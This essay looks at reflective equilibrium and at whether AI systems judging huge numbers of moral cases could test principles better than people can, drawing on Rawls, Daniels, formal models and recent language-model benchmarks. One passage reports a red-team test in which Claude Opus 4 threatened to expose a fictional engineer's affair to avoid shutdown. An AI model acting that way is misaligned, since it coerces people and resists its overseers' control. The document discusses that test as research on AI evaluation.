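# Exhaustive case-testing: whether AI could do reflective equilibrium better by judging more cases

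## Reflective equilibrium and the part that cases play in it

Reflective equilibrium is a method of working out what to believe about right and wrong. A person starts with moral judgments about particular cases and general principles that seem to lie behind them, looks for conflicts between the two, and revises one or the other until they fit together. The name also refers to the end state, in which principles and judgments support one another. The American philosopher John Rawls named the method in 1971, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Much of the method consists of judging cases, which are described situations, real or imagined, that call for a moral verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong". This raises the question of whether a machine able to judge millions of cases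 could do the job better than a philosopher who judges a few dozen.

### From induction to justice

The method has been used outside ethics from the start. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), asked what justifies the rules of inductive logic, the rules for reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not. His answer, as the philosopher Norman Daniels tells it in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, was that we check a rule against the particular inferences we already accept, and correct an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to give up. For example, a gambler who has seen red come up six times might bet on black because black is "due". Many of us find that inference natural, but it conflicts with rules that account for many other inferences we would never abandon, so we reject it and keep the rules.

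Critics of Goodman asked why fit with our practice of reasoning should justify anything if that practice needs correcting. Daniels answers that the standards we use to correct it also grew out of practice. Logicians arrived at them partly by noticing which inferences people drop once they see that those inferences conflict with others they want to keep.

Even before Goodman's book, Rawls (1951) proposed a version for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, which compared ethics to inductive logic and looked for principles that would reproduce, case by case, the verdicts of competent judges. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) credited Goodman with parallel remarks and applied the method to the design of a just society. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, then asked whether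 those principles would match our firmest convictions, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If they clash, either the description of the choice or the convictions must change. Rawls called such convictions "provisional fixed points" because even they could be revised. He thought we are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and he hoped the principles would guide our judgments there.

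He did not expect an equilibrium to be permanent, because further reflection or a single awkward case can upset it and restart the process.

### The steps

Reflective equilibrium starts with a person's moral judgments, including those she has already made and those she discovers only when someone describes a case. In *Methodology*, the bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum give the example of someone who reacts differently to a doctor injecting a lethal drug than to a doctor withdrawing life support from a similar patient. She thereby discovers that she believes in a moral difference between killing and letting die. Rawls remarked that the judgments we are prepared to make are potentially infinite in number and variety. He compared finding the principles behind them to writing the grammar of a language that its speakers use fluently but cannot explain.

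The next step is to keep only considered judgments, which a person makes in conditions that favour getting them right, with the ability, opportunity and desire to do so. Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. DeGrazia and Millum add haste and anger, and mention the adulterer who concludes that adultery is harmless.

The *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* had been much stricter. Rawls admitted only judgments on actual conflicts of interest, preferably ordinary and not too difficult ones, which excluded all hypothetical cases. (Philosophers have since used imaginary cases freely, and still argue about whether they should.) He also required judgments to be stable, so that competent judges at other times and places would give the same verdict on similar cases. Finally, the judge could not reach the verdict by consciously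 applying the principle being tested, because a verdict reached that way would always agree with the principle.

Philosophers disagree about how many initial judgments to discard. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right views who feels slightly drawn towards equality but isn't confident about it. Discarding his unconfident judgments would remove the ones that might have led him to better views.

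The person then proposes principles that would account for the remaining judgments, and tries those principles on further cases. Eventually a principle implies a verdict that she rejects. She can give up or amend the principle, give up the verdict, or argue that the two do not really conflict. As a rule of thumb, she revises whichever is weaker. A verdict is weak if she was never very sure of it, and weaker still if she can explain how she came to hold it by mistake. Rawls's example from 1951 is blame. People often blame someone for a trait that person could not have avoided having. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves blame for what they could not help, many decide that the rule is right and the blaming was wrong.

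Philosophers have since written formal models of this back-and-forth, but in ordinary use no formula settles which side is weaker. The person decides.

### A promise, twice revised

Suppose Ines wants to know when a promise binds. She begins with three judgments. First, someone who borrowed £200 from a friend and promised to pay it back must do so, even though the friend has forgotten the loan. Second, a man who promised to help his sister move house but stayed in bed did wrong. Third, people who let you down once have no further claim on you. She drops the third because she made it in anger, while waiting in the rain for a plumber. The other two suggest a simple principle, that you should always do what you have promised.

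Ines then considers a case in which a man on his way to lunch with a friend finds a cyclist lying injured on an empty road. If he stops, he breaks his promise to be at lunch. The principle implies that he should carry on, but Ines is certain that he should stop. She could deny the conflict by saying that anyone who agrees to lunch silently adds "barring emergencies", but she would then have to say what counts as an emergency, which is the same work as revising the principle. She could add an exception for injured cyclists. DeGrazia and Millum call such a repair ad hoc, because it deals with the awkward case and has almost no consequences for any other, so there is nothing new to test. Ines does better with a general revision: do what you have promised, unless breaking the promise would prevent a harm far worse than any it causes.

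She tries this on another case. A man promised a neighbour, who was emigrating, that he would put flowers on her mother's grave every spring. After two years he stops, because it is a nuisance. The neighbour will never know. Ines's first verdict is that he may stop. The revised principle implies that he may not, since stopping prevents no real harm. She considers an exception for promises whose breach the other person never discovers, but sees that it would also release the borrower whose friend has forgotten the loan. She is far surer about the loan than about the flowers. She also remembers a very similar promise that she failed to keep last year, and begins to suspect that she reached the lenient verdict a little too easily. So this time she revises her verdict rather than the principle.

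### Three jobs for a case

The cases in this example did different work, and the differences matter for any claim that more cases make for better ethics.

Ines's starting judgments came from the loan and the house move. When cases serve this purpose, the conditions under which people judge them matter a lot, and so does their variety. If Ines had thought only about loans, she would have ended up with a rule about debt.

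The cyclist case refuted a principle. In 1951 Rawls held that the only way to show that a set of principles is unsatisfactory is to produce specifiable cases where the principles either contradict our considered judgments or yield no verdict. A single case can be enough, provided the judgment about it survives reflection. Such cases are easier to find for a precise and wide-ranging principle than for a vague one, and DeGrazia and Millum warn against rejecting a theory merely because its clarity makes it an easy target.

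Cases can also help us choose between principles that have agreed so far. Ines has overlooked a rival to her revised principle, which adds a clause saying that a promise lapses when nobody would be worse off if it were broken. The two principles give the same verdicts on the loan, the house move and the cyclist, and would do so on ten thousand more forgotten loans. DeGrazia and Millum describe the general problem, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. Just as infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data, more than one moral theory will fit any finite set of considered judgments. To choose between two theories by cases, we need a case on which they disagree. Otherwise we have to compare other merits, such as how plausible each principle is by itself, the range of questions it can answer, and its simplicity.

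The flowers on the grave are the kind of case Ines needs, but she has just decided that her judgment about them is unreliable. So she looks for another case, one in which she has no stake. An executor promised a dying man to scatter his ashes at sea, but tips them into a flower bed because parking at the harbour is expensive. Ines thinks this is plainly wrong. Her judgment counts against the rival principle, as long as the dead man is no worse off because of where his ashes are.

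### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Further verdicts about promises will not settle whether a dead man can be worse off, because that is a question about persons and harm. It belongs to what Daniels calls background theory, the use of which is one difference between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to the judgments she already has and smooths out the irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant moral, psychological or economic theories from outside the topic. Every part remains open to revision. Rawls described both versions in 1971, a few years before they were given these names, and thought only the wide one was of real interest to moral philosophy.

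The narrow version can succeed too easily, because it can describe a person's moral views without justifying them. Daniels notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one person may reach a utilitarian equilibrium (roughly, whatever produces the most well-being is right) and another a Kantian one, and the method gives no reason to prefer either. Making judgments consistent also does not remove bias from them, and Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, adds that the judgments themselves may reflect only class or cultural background, self-interest or historical accident.

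Background theories help only if they have independent support. If Ines's only reason for believing that the dead can be worse off is that the executor's conduct strikes her as wrong, citing that belief gives her principle no more support than her original judgment did. Daniels therefore asks that background theories rest at least partly on something other than the judgments the principles are meant to explain.

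The wide version requires examining every possible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls conceded that nobody can do this, and doubted whether the idea of "all" of them even makes sense. In practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar alternatives. He also left open whether there is only one equilibrium, since the one a person reaches might depend on her initial judgments or the course of her reflection.

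Daniels wanted background theories partly to protect against accidental generalizations, which are principles that happen to fit the cases so far but don't state anything that really matters morally. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael DePaul objected that a person might weed these out simply by considering enough cases. Margaret Holmgren suggested using both background theories and more cases. Considering enough cases is hard for a human being, but a computer can produce verdicts quickly and at little expense.

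### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language model is a program that, given some text, computes how probable each possible next word or fragment of a word is. To get a verdict from one, a researcher writes a prompt containing the case, a question, and often a list of permitted answers. Software then draws the next fragment at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models produce written reasoning before the verdict. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield "permissible" on one run and "wrong" on the next, so researchers often ask many times and report the share of each answer. They can also lower a setting called temperature, which makes the likeliest fragments even more likely to be drawn. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including its own answer, that the model can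 take into account at once. The model itself does not change between questions. A chat program appears to remember a conversation because it sends the earlier exchanges along with each new question, and those earlier cases can influence later verdicts. A researcher can prevent this with a stateless call, which sends each case with no record of the others, whereas a person who has just judged forty cases cannot erase them from memory before judging the next.

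## The argument that a machine could test more cases, premise by premise

A machine that starts every case afresh, and never has to stop for the night, looks well suited to the part of reflective equilibrium that consists of judging cases. The argument that it would do this better than people has four premises:

1. People test moral principles on few cases, and they judge those cases unevenly.
2. A machine can judge very many cases, without fatigue, order effects (changes of verdict caused only by the order of the cases or of the possible answers) or selective attention.
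3. The more cases a principle survives, the more support it has.
4. The cases that the machine judges are the ones that matter.

If all four are true, a machine can test moral principles better than people can.

This argument is a reconstruction, with premises drawn from different philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, and none of the works discussed below combines all four. *How Machines Might Help Us Achieve Breakthroughs in Ethical Theory* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) proposed using machines to help moral philosophy before today's language models existed. Most later writers defend some version of premises 1 and 2, usually to support a more modest proposal, such as a program that gives moral advice. They say much less about whether surviving more cases gives a principle more support, or whether the cases are the right ones. The conclusion requires both to be true, since more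 cases about forgotten loans would not have helped Ines choose between her two principles.

### What is wrong with human judges

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who had a few minutes at three in the morning to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Hospital ethics committees meet in better conditions, but their members rarely have time to review everything and may listen to some colleagues more readily than to others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace most moral error to ignorance, confusion, bias, forgetfulness, inattention and strong emotion. They think it fair to count these as errors because people already criticise one another's judgments on these grounds. Rawls excluded judgments affected by many of the same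 things when he defined considered judgments.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) make a similar complaint in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They call people "suboptimal information processors", who often lack the time to gather the relevant facts, or have the facts but let emotion override them. In one of their examples, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they cause more illness and death. If liberty matters in one epidemic, it presumably matters in the others, so this looks like inconsistent judgment, though the diseases also differ in how they spread.

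These complaints are about how people judge. People clearly judge few cases. A philosopher who spent forty hours a week doing nothing but judging cases, at five minutes each, would take about four years to judge 100,000. Finding out how much fatigue and the order of cases affect moral verdicts takes experiments.

### What the machine is supposed to do better

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that AI, when properly programmed, "will not forget or fail to attend to any information", and that it will not be confused by complexity or misled by intense emotion. They are more careful about bias, claiming only that AI could reduce it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that AI can also reproduce or worsen existing bias against marginalised groups.

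Giubilini and Savulescu start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Their artificial moral advisor would have the last three qualities but would take its moral criteria from its user. By "consistent" they mean that it gives the same output whenever the criteria, the facts it selects as relevant and the type of advice requested are the same. This doesn't guarantee that the program will select the same facts when someone describes the same case in different words. They were imagining software that applies explicit criteria, like an app that finds restaurants serving humanely raised meat. A language model doesn't automatically have even this consistency, because it chooses its words partly at random.

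More recent statements make similar claims with varying confidence. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* says that emotions often stop people applying a rule to everyone in the same way, whereas programmers can make machines follow the rule because machines have no desires of their own. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the idea more cautiously, describing such advisors as "ostensibly free from human limitations". In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog predicts that superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, "wouldn't display biases of the standard sorts". For example, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualise it, and an AI might not. The post gives about a 60% chance that the world could, even in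 principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) question whether selective attention is a defect. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, they restate the promise as freedom from "attentional lapses, framing effects, and cognitive biases", but object that moral values conflict every day and that people manage to decide partly by considering a problem from one perspective at a time. If keeping a promise would hurt someone's feelings, for example, attending to only one of these concerns lets me act. This seems right about everyday decisions but less persuasive about testing principles, since overlooking a relevant fact is a poor way to find out whether a principle handles it. Their other objection applies better to testing principles. They argue that people have no fixed set of values for a program to record, because they partly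 reconstruct their values in each situation. If so, a machine's verdicts may be steadier than the values of the person whose judgments it is supposed to represent.

### Whose verdicts count

A principle survives a case when what it implies agrees with a considered judgment about that case. Each test therefore requires working out what the principle implies and judging the case independently. If a machine did only the first, a person would still have to judge all 100,000 cases, at five minutes each.

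The artificial moral advisor is close to this. Suppose a user tells it that she wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, and it advises her to give most of her income to charity. She finds this excessive. She might then conclude that giving a substantial share is a duty, soften her principle, or give up utilitarianism. Giubilini and Savulescu call the advice an "external contribution" to her reflective equilibrium. The advisor could also ask her what she thinks is appropriate in various circumstances and work out rules from her answers. In both cases she supplies the verdicts, so her patience limits how many there are.

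The machine could instead predict human verdicts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a design in which perhaps 1,000 people write down moral problems in their own words and say which option is wrong. Each of them then judges perhaps 100 problems that others wrote, which alone would produce 100,000 verdicts. A program learns from nine tenths of the problems, tries to predict the verdicts on the remaining tenth, and after revision is tested on an entirely new set. The aim is to predict what the surgeon would say if he were less tired and less hurried. They object that this takes an enormous amount of data and can't explain why an act is wrong, and they prefer a hybrid that starts from features people regard as morally relevant. The design has a further problem for exhaustive case-testing, because the more a new case differs from those the program learned from, the more the program's verdict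 is a guess about what people would think. A person would still need to confirm any apparent counterexample found that way.

The boldest option is to count the machine's own verdicts. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar says he thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. As evidence, he cites how well they decide which requests to answer, over "quadrillions of inference calls", and he welcomes them as a new way to test moral theories. One test he has in mind would compare the results of an AI that follows a theory's criterion of right action directly with those of an AI that follows a decision procedure (a practical method for choosing). He does not have mass polls of machine verdicts in mind, and he declines to define moral competence as matching a set of objectively correct answers.

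In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith raises a problem for relying on a machine's verdicts about unfamiliar cases. He works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself. He compares our moral intuitions to training data from a limited range of cases, which philosophers then try to extend. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and we may still care that the extension is recognisably ours. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reason as we would want, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

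Even more important for premise 3, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that "reasoning might only push one towards greater coherence" and leave wrong starting points in place, which is the same worry that narrow equilibrium raises. If a judge who gives no weight to the pain of animals tests a principle that also gives it none, a million cases about farms will produce no counterexample, because the judge and the principle share that assumption.

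Whether a principle survives may also depend more on how hard someone tries to break it than on how many times they try. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares reflective equilibrium with red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make an AI system misbehave. He treats a successful attack as a counterexample. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, which ordinary conversations would not have revealed. Brophy wants developers to be able to revise a model's principles, as well as its behaviour, in response to failures like this. He leaves the reflection to the developers because he thinks the model only produces outputs and has no beliefs to revise.

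### Volume, evenness and coverage

The argument conflates three advantages that a judge might have. Volume is the number of cases judged. Evenness is judging each case in the same way, unaffected by irrelevant factors such as tiredness or case order. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of case that the judged cases include.

Ines concluded that people should keep their promises unless breaking one would prevent a harm far worse than any it causes. Three people offer to test this principle for her.

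Tomas judges 5,000 promises over a year, but his verdicts are inconsistent and cover only one kind of promise. All the cases are promises to repay loans between friends, and he is strict before lunch and lenient afterwards, so borrowers with identical excuses get different verdicts.

Ruth also judges promises about loans between friends, but only four of them, one each morning when she is rested. A month later she judges them again in reverse order and reaches the same verdicts, so she has evenness but nothing else.

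Priya judges six promises in one evening: a loan, promises to a child, a dying parent and an employer, a promise to help a friend cheat in an exam, and a promise to a mugger, who made his victim swear to bring him another £50 the next day. By the end she is tired, and the cheating case has put her in a bad mood. She has more coverage than the other two, but little volume or evenness.

Priya finds the problem. If the victim breaks his promise, he keeps £50 and the mugger goes without it. Breaking it prevents no far worse harm, so Ines's principle implies that he should pay. Priya thinks he owes the mugger nothing. Given her state, she should check that verdict in the morning, but if it stands, she has a counterexample. Tomas and Ruth could have judged loans for the rest of their lives without meeting it, and a machine could judge ten million loans with perfect steadiness and not meet it either.

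The three advantages help one another. Covering six kinds of promise takes at least six cases, so coverage requires some volume. Evenness helps show why two cases were judged differently. If Priya had judged breaking a freely made promise to pay £50 more harshly than breaking the one to the mugger, she would want to know that the threat explained the difference, not the time of day. But an even judge can still be wrong, as a machine that answered "permissible" to everything would be, even though case order would never sway it. Lazar gives the less artificial example of models that are trained to follow rules themselves and also press their users to comply with rules, including absurd or unjust ones.

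Claims about other advantages of AI can easily be mistaken for the claim that it could test more cases. In Scientific American's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", because a person can learn from only so many books and experiences while a model "basically knows the Internet". He is describing how much material a model has learned from, which is different from the number of cases on which anyone has tested a principle. Discover magazine reported that the AI researcher Mark Riedl hoped the volume of literature would filter out individual biases. It might, where writers' biases differ and cancel out, but a bias that most of them share would remain.

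Coverage gets the least attention, although Lazar's work suggests why it is hard. He argues that AI agents will face a "combinatorial explosion" of situations, too many to write a rule for each. A list of cases has the same problem, because thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in more than a billion ways. Many of those combinations won't matter morally, but somebody has to decide which do, and premise 4 assumes they have decided well.

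In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's design, participants choose the cases by writing down whatever moral problems occur to them. Giubilini and Savulescu would deliberately leave some cases out, using filters that stop their advisor from recommending killing or stealing. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable when killing or stealing is justified, but say such situations are very rare, so it would still be useful for most everyday decisions. This is reasonable for choosing a restaurant, but leaving those cases out is a serious omission when testing moral principles, because rival principles disagree most clearly on questions such as whether one may kill or steal to prevent something worse.

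## Programs that have tested principles and models against many cases

When Ines gave up her lenient verdict about the flowers, she relied on her own sense of which side was weaker. A program that makes such revisions across thousands of cases needs a rule for deciding which side is weaker. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, proposed one as part of a formal model of the whole method, precise enough for a computer to run.

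### A formula for deciding what to revise

The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about one topic. For promises, the list might include "the borrower must repay the forgotten loan", "the man may stop bringing flowers" and "people should always do what they have promised", along with the negation of each. The modeller also writes down which sentences follow from which others. An agent's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. She can leave some questions open, and her commitments may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her principles are a theory, meaning a consistent set of sentences from the same list.

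The program scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways. *Account* measures how well the two agree. It falls when a commitment contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it, and also when the theory implies something the agent hasn't accepted. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness* falls when the agent drops commitments she started with, although she can add new ones at no cost. The overall value of a combination is a weighted sum:

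$$Z = \alpha_A \times \text{account} + \alpha_S \times \text{systematicity} + \alpha_F \times \text{faithfulness}$$

The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented scores, that Ines would get 0.8 for account and 1 for faithfulness if she kept her verdict about the flowers, and 1 and 0.8 if she revised it. Systematicity is the same either way, because her theory doesn't change. If account has a weight of 0.5 and faithfulness 0.3, revising the verdict scores 0.04 higher. If we swap those weights, keeping it scores 0.04 higher. The formula makes the decision explicit, but somebody has to choose the weights, which largely means deciding how stubborn Ines should be about her first judgments.

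The agent begins with her initial commitments and any theory. The program finds the theory that gives the highest *Z* with those commitments, then the commitments that give the highest *Z* with that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always reaches such a fixed point and that *Z* never falls along the way. They ran the program on a topic with seven sentences and their negations, starting from four different sets of commitments, and argue that the results resemble what philosophers would call reflective equilibrium. Mutual adjustment sometimes improved the agent's commitments, as defenders of the method had claimed it would.

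A topic of seven sentences is very small. An agent can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible sets of commitments, and a computer can easily check them all. With 100 sentences there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets, so a program would need shortcuts and might miss the best one. The modeller also has to list every case at the start. Priya found the flaw in Ines's principle by thinking of a promise to a mugger. This program could work out what such a promise implies for the principle, but only if the modeller had already thought of it.

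### Whether the end point depends on the path

Rawls left open whether the equilibrium a person reaches depends on where she starts. In this model it can, partly because her faithfulness score is higher the closer she stays to her initial commitments. It can also depend on her starting point because the procedure alternates between changing the theory and changing the commitments, so it can stop at a combination that could be improved only by changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues prove that every fixed point has the highest available *Z* when account has all the weight or none of it, and leave open when this holds for the settings in between.

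In what they call a full equilibrium, the combination has the highest *Z*, and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing she hasn't accepted. Some combinations have the highest *Z* but fail the second condition, for instance because dropping one last awkward commitment would reduce faithfulness too much.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much broader set of simulations with the original model and three variants. The results depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and they concluded that they could give no general verdict on how well the models perform. This is a problem for exhaustive case-testing because adding cases lengthens the list of sentences, and good behaviour on a short list is weak evidence of good behaviour on a long one.

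Agreement between people is even harder to reach. In simulations with the model of Beisbart and colleagues, agents who start from different commitments end up with more similar views, but not all with the same ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria. If real reflection works anything like this, two machines that start from different verdicts could still disagree after each has tested its principles against the same million cases and resolved every conflict.

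### Learning principles from people's verdicts

Before language models could give moral advice, Anderson and Anderson built GenEth, a program that derived principles from ethicists' verdicts. For each case, an ethicist stated which act was right and how far each available act satisfied or violated duties such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy. The program searched for a principle that fit all the verdicts so far, and searched again whenever a new verdict didn't fit. It stopped when it had a principle that covered every case.

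Counterexamples therefore changed the principle, which doesn't happen in most later programs. However, the program treated the ethicists' verdicts as correct, so it only ever revised the principle. The supply of cases also depended on the ethicists' time, and people had to describe each case in terms of duties before the program could use it. Brophy sees a similar weakness in MedEthEx, an earlier medical adviser from the same line of work, which he groups with hand-coded systems. He thinks such systems are transparent but cope poorly with new dilemmas, partly because of the combinatorial explosion that also worries Lazar.

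*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023), by Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, proposes that a person and an AI system share a set of principles, a collection of decisions that people have already found morally acceptable, and background theories, all of which they can revise together. In the paper's example, someone wants to negotiate fairly with the help of a program. A fair outcome might give each side a share in proportion to what it put in, give both sides comparable shares, or give more to the side with the greater need. The program can calculate how an offer scores on different measures of fairness, and either partner can point out that something looks wrong. They then discuss what to change, and the person has the final say. The process has no end point, because both partners keep monitoring the results. The paper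 presents a design and doesn't test it, so it provides no evidence about how well people would reflect with such a partner or how many cases they could handle.

### Searching for conflicts in a company's rules

AI companies also write principles, and they have stronger practical reasons than most philosophers to find out where those principles fail. OpenAI publishes a model specification, which sets out how its language models should behave, and uses it to train them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used machine-written cases to look for contradictions and gaps in such documents.

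The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had three language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The models also wrote versions slanted towards each value. This produced more than 410,000 requests, from which the researchers picked a varied set of 300,000.

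The twelve models gave too many answers to read in full, so the researchers used disagreement between the models to choose which requests to examine. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured how widely the scores were spread. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

They then asked three language models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. For 1.1% of requests in a random sample, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers. The rate rose to 5.1% for requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In a further comparison, it was 9.7% for the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% for those with the least.

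Zhang and colleagues found requests for which five quite different answers all broke the rules, perhaps because no answer could have kept them. Helping the user broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions. Other requests showed that the specification was too vague. When a user asked about building weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer because the specification did not distinguish helpful refusals from unhelpful ones.

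This is a good use of so many cases, since it narrows hundreds of thousands to a manageable number of promising ones. The judges were not especially reliable, though. Any two agreed on only about 70% of answers, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the specification differently. Searching for disagreement is a poor way to find mistakes that all the models share. Safety filters also blocked many attempts to write requests about dangerous biology and chemistry, so the set contains too few of the requests where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

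The researchers leave it to developers to rewrite the rules, and Brophy also wants developers to do this after a successful red-team attack. He argues that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written "constitution", resembles reflective equilibrium but adjusts in only one direction, changing the answers to fit the principles without changing the principles. He compares this to the US Supreme Court, which can reinterpret the Constitution but not amend it. Anthropic has since replaced its early constitution with a new document, as Lazar mentions, so its principles change over time. To do something like what Ines did, the developers would have to change a principle because of the particular cases it got wrong, or explain why they kept it.

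### Testing whether a model agrees with itself

Most other large tests have no principle to revise. They check whether a language model's answers fit together.

EthicsSuite is a collection of 20,000 moral situations. Its designers describe equilibrium as a fixed point, much as Beisbart and colleagues do. A model reaches it when reconsidering its advice no longer changes that advice. They tested seven language models, and on average 81.22% of the test cases led to inconsistent suggestions. However, a model revises its advice about only one situation at a time, so it could reach a fixed point in all 20,000 without forming a general principle or detecting conflicts between its advice in different situations.

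*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) compares models' answers across cases. It uses 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing more of something desirable than the last. In an invented example, the statements describe protecting larger and larger areas of rainforest. A model that would rather protect 1,000 hectares than build a library should also prefer protecting 5,000 hectares to building the library. A language model wrote the variations in each ladder, and the researchers discarded ladders whose order was doubtful.

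They then compared every statement on each ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times each, reversing the order of the two options half the time. For each ladder and each comparison statement, they plotted how often the model chose the ladder's statement as the amount increased. The ladder passes if that share never falls from one step to the next. Each model faced 3,000 of these tests, and its score is the percentage it passed, so a higher score means more coherence. (Lazar describes the score as the percentage of violations in his essay, but he also treats the lowest score as the worst, which fits the definition in the paper.)

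The average score across 16 models and settings was 59.5%. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The highest, 80.1%, came from Claude Opus 4.6 with written reasoning. When choosing directly between two statements from the same ladder, the models correctly ranked more as better about 97% of the time, but their answers often didn't follow that order when they compared the statements with something else. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the smallest going from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered the score of the assistant version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

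The test is harsh because a single small dip counts as a failure even if the model's preference rises overall. It is also lenient, which matters more here, because a model that always chose the library, however much rainforest was on offer, would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score but also the smallest share of tests, 58%, in which its preference rose by a statistically detectable amount. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from not responding to the amount of rainforest.

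### How averaging can invent a principle

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the moral judgments of five language models were transitive. They showed the models pairs of wrongs that violated different moral values, such as care, loyalty and sanctity, and asked which was worse. Judgments are transitive if a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. If it judges C worse than A instead, no ranking of the three wrongs can explain its answers.

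The researchers used wrongs at six levels of severity and presented the options in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. Instead of asking each question many times, they read the probability that the model assigned to each answer. In 60% of the sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. The model followed a ranking firmly, with a probability of at least 90% for each pair, in only 13% of the sets. The researchers also considered whether a model might be switching between several sensible rankings, but only 22% of the sets fitted that description. These results cover only the models' immediate answers, and the models might do better if they could write out their reasoning first.

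When the researchers averaged each model's answers across its 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad, and most people give a similar ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets, so the similarity doesn't show that the models had learned ordinary human priorities.

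An invented example shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that a model picks the first of two wrongs as the worse one.

| Judgment | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A is worse than B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B is worse than C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A is worse than C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In set 1, the model's likelier answers are that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, which is a circle. Its likelier answers in set 2 form a circle in the opposite direction. The averages in the last column, however, give a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C, so a reader who saw only that column would conclude that the model followed a principle it followed in neither set.

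This is a serious problem for exhaustive case-testing, because averaging is the obvious way to handle a very large number of verdicts. More cases will often make the average steadier, but even a steady average may not match the verdicts of any real judge. To find out whether a principle explains the verdicts, researchers have to check it against the separate sets before combining them.

### Consistent and no wiser

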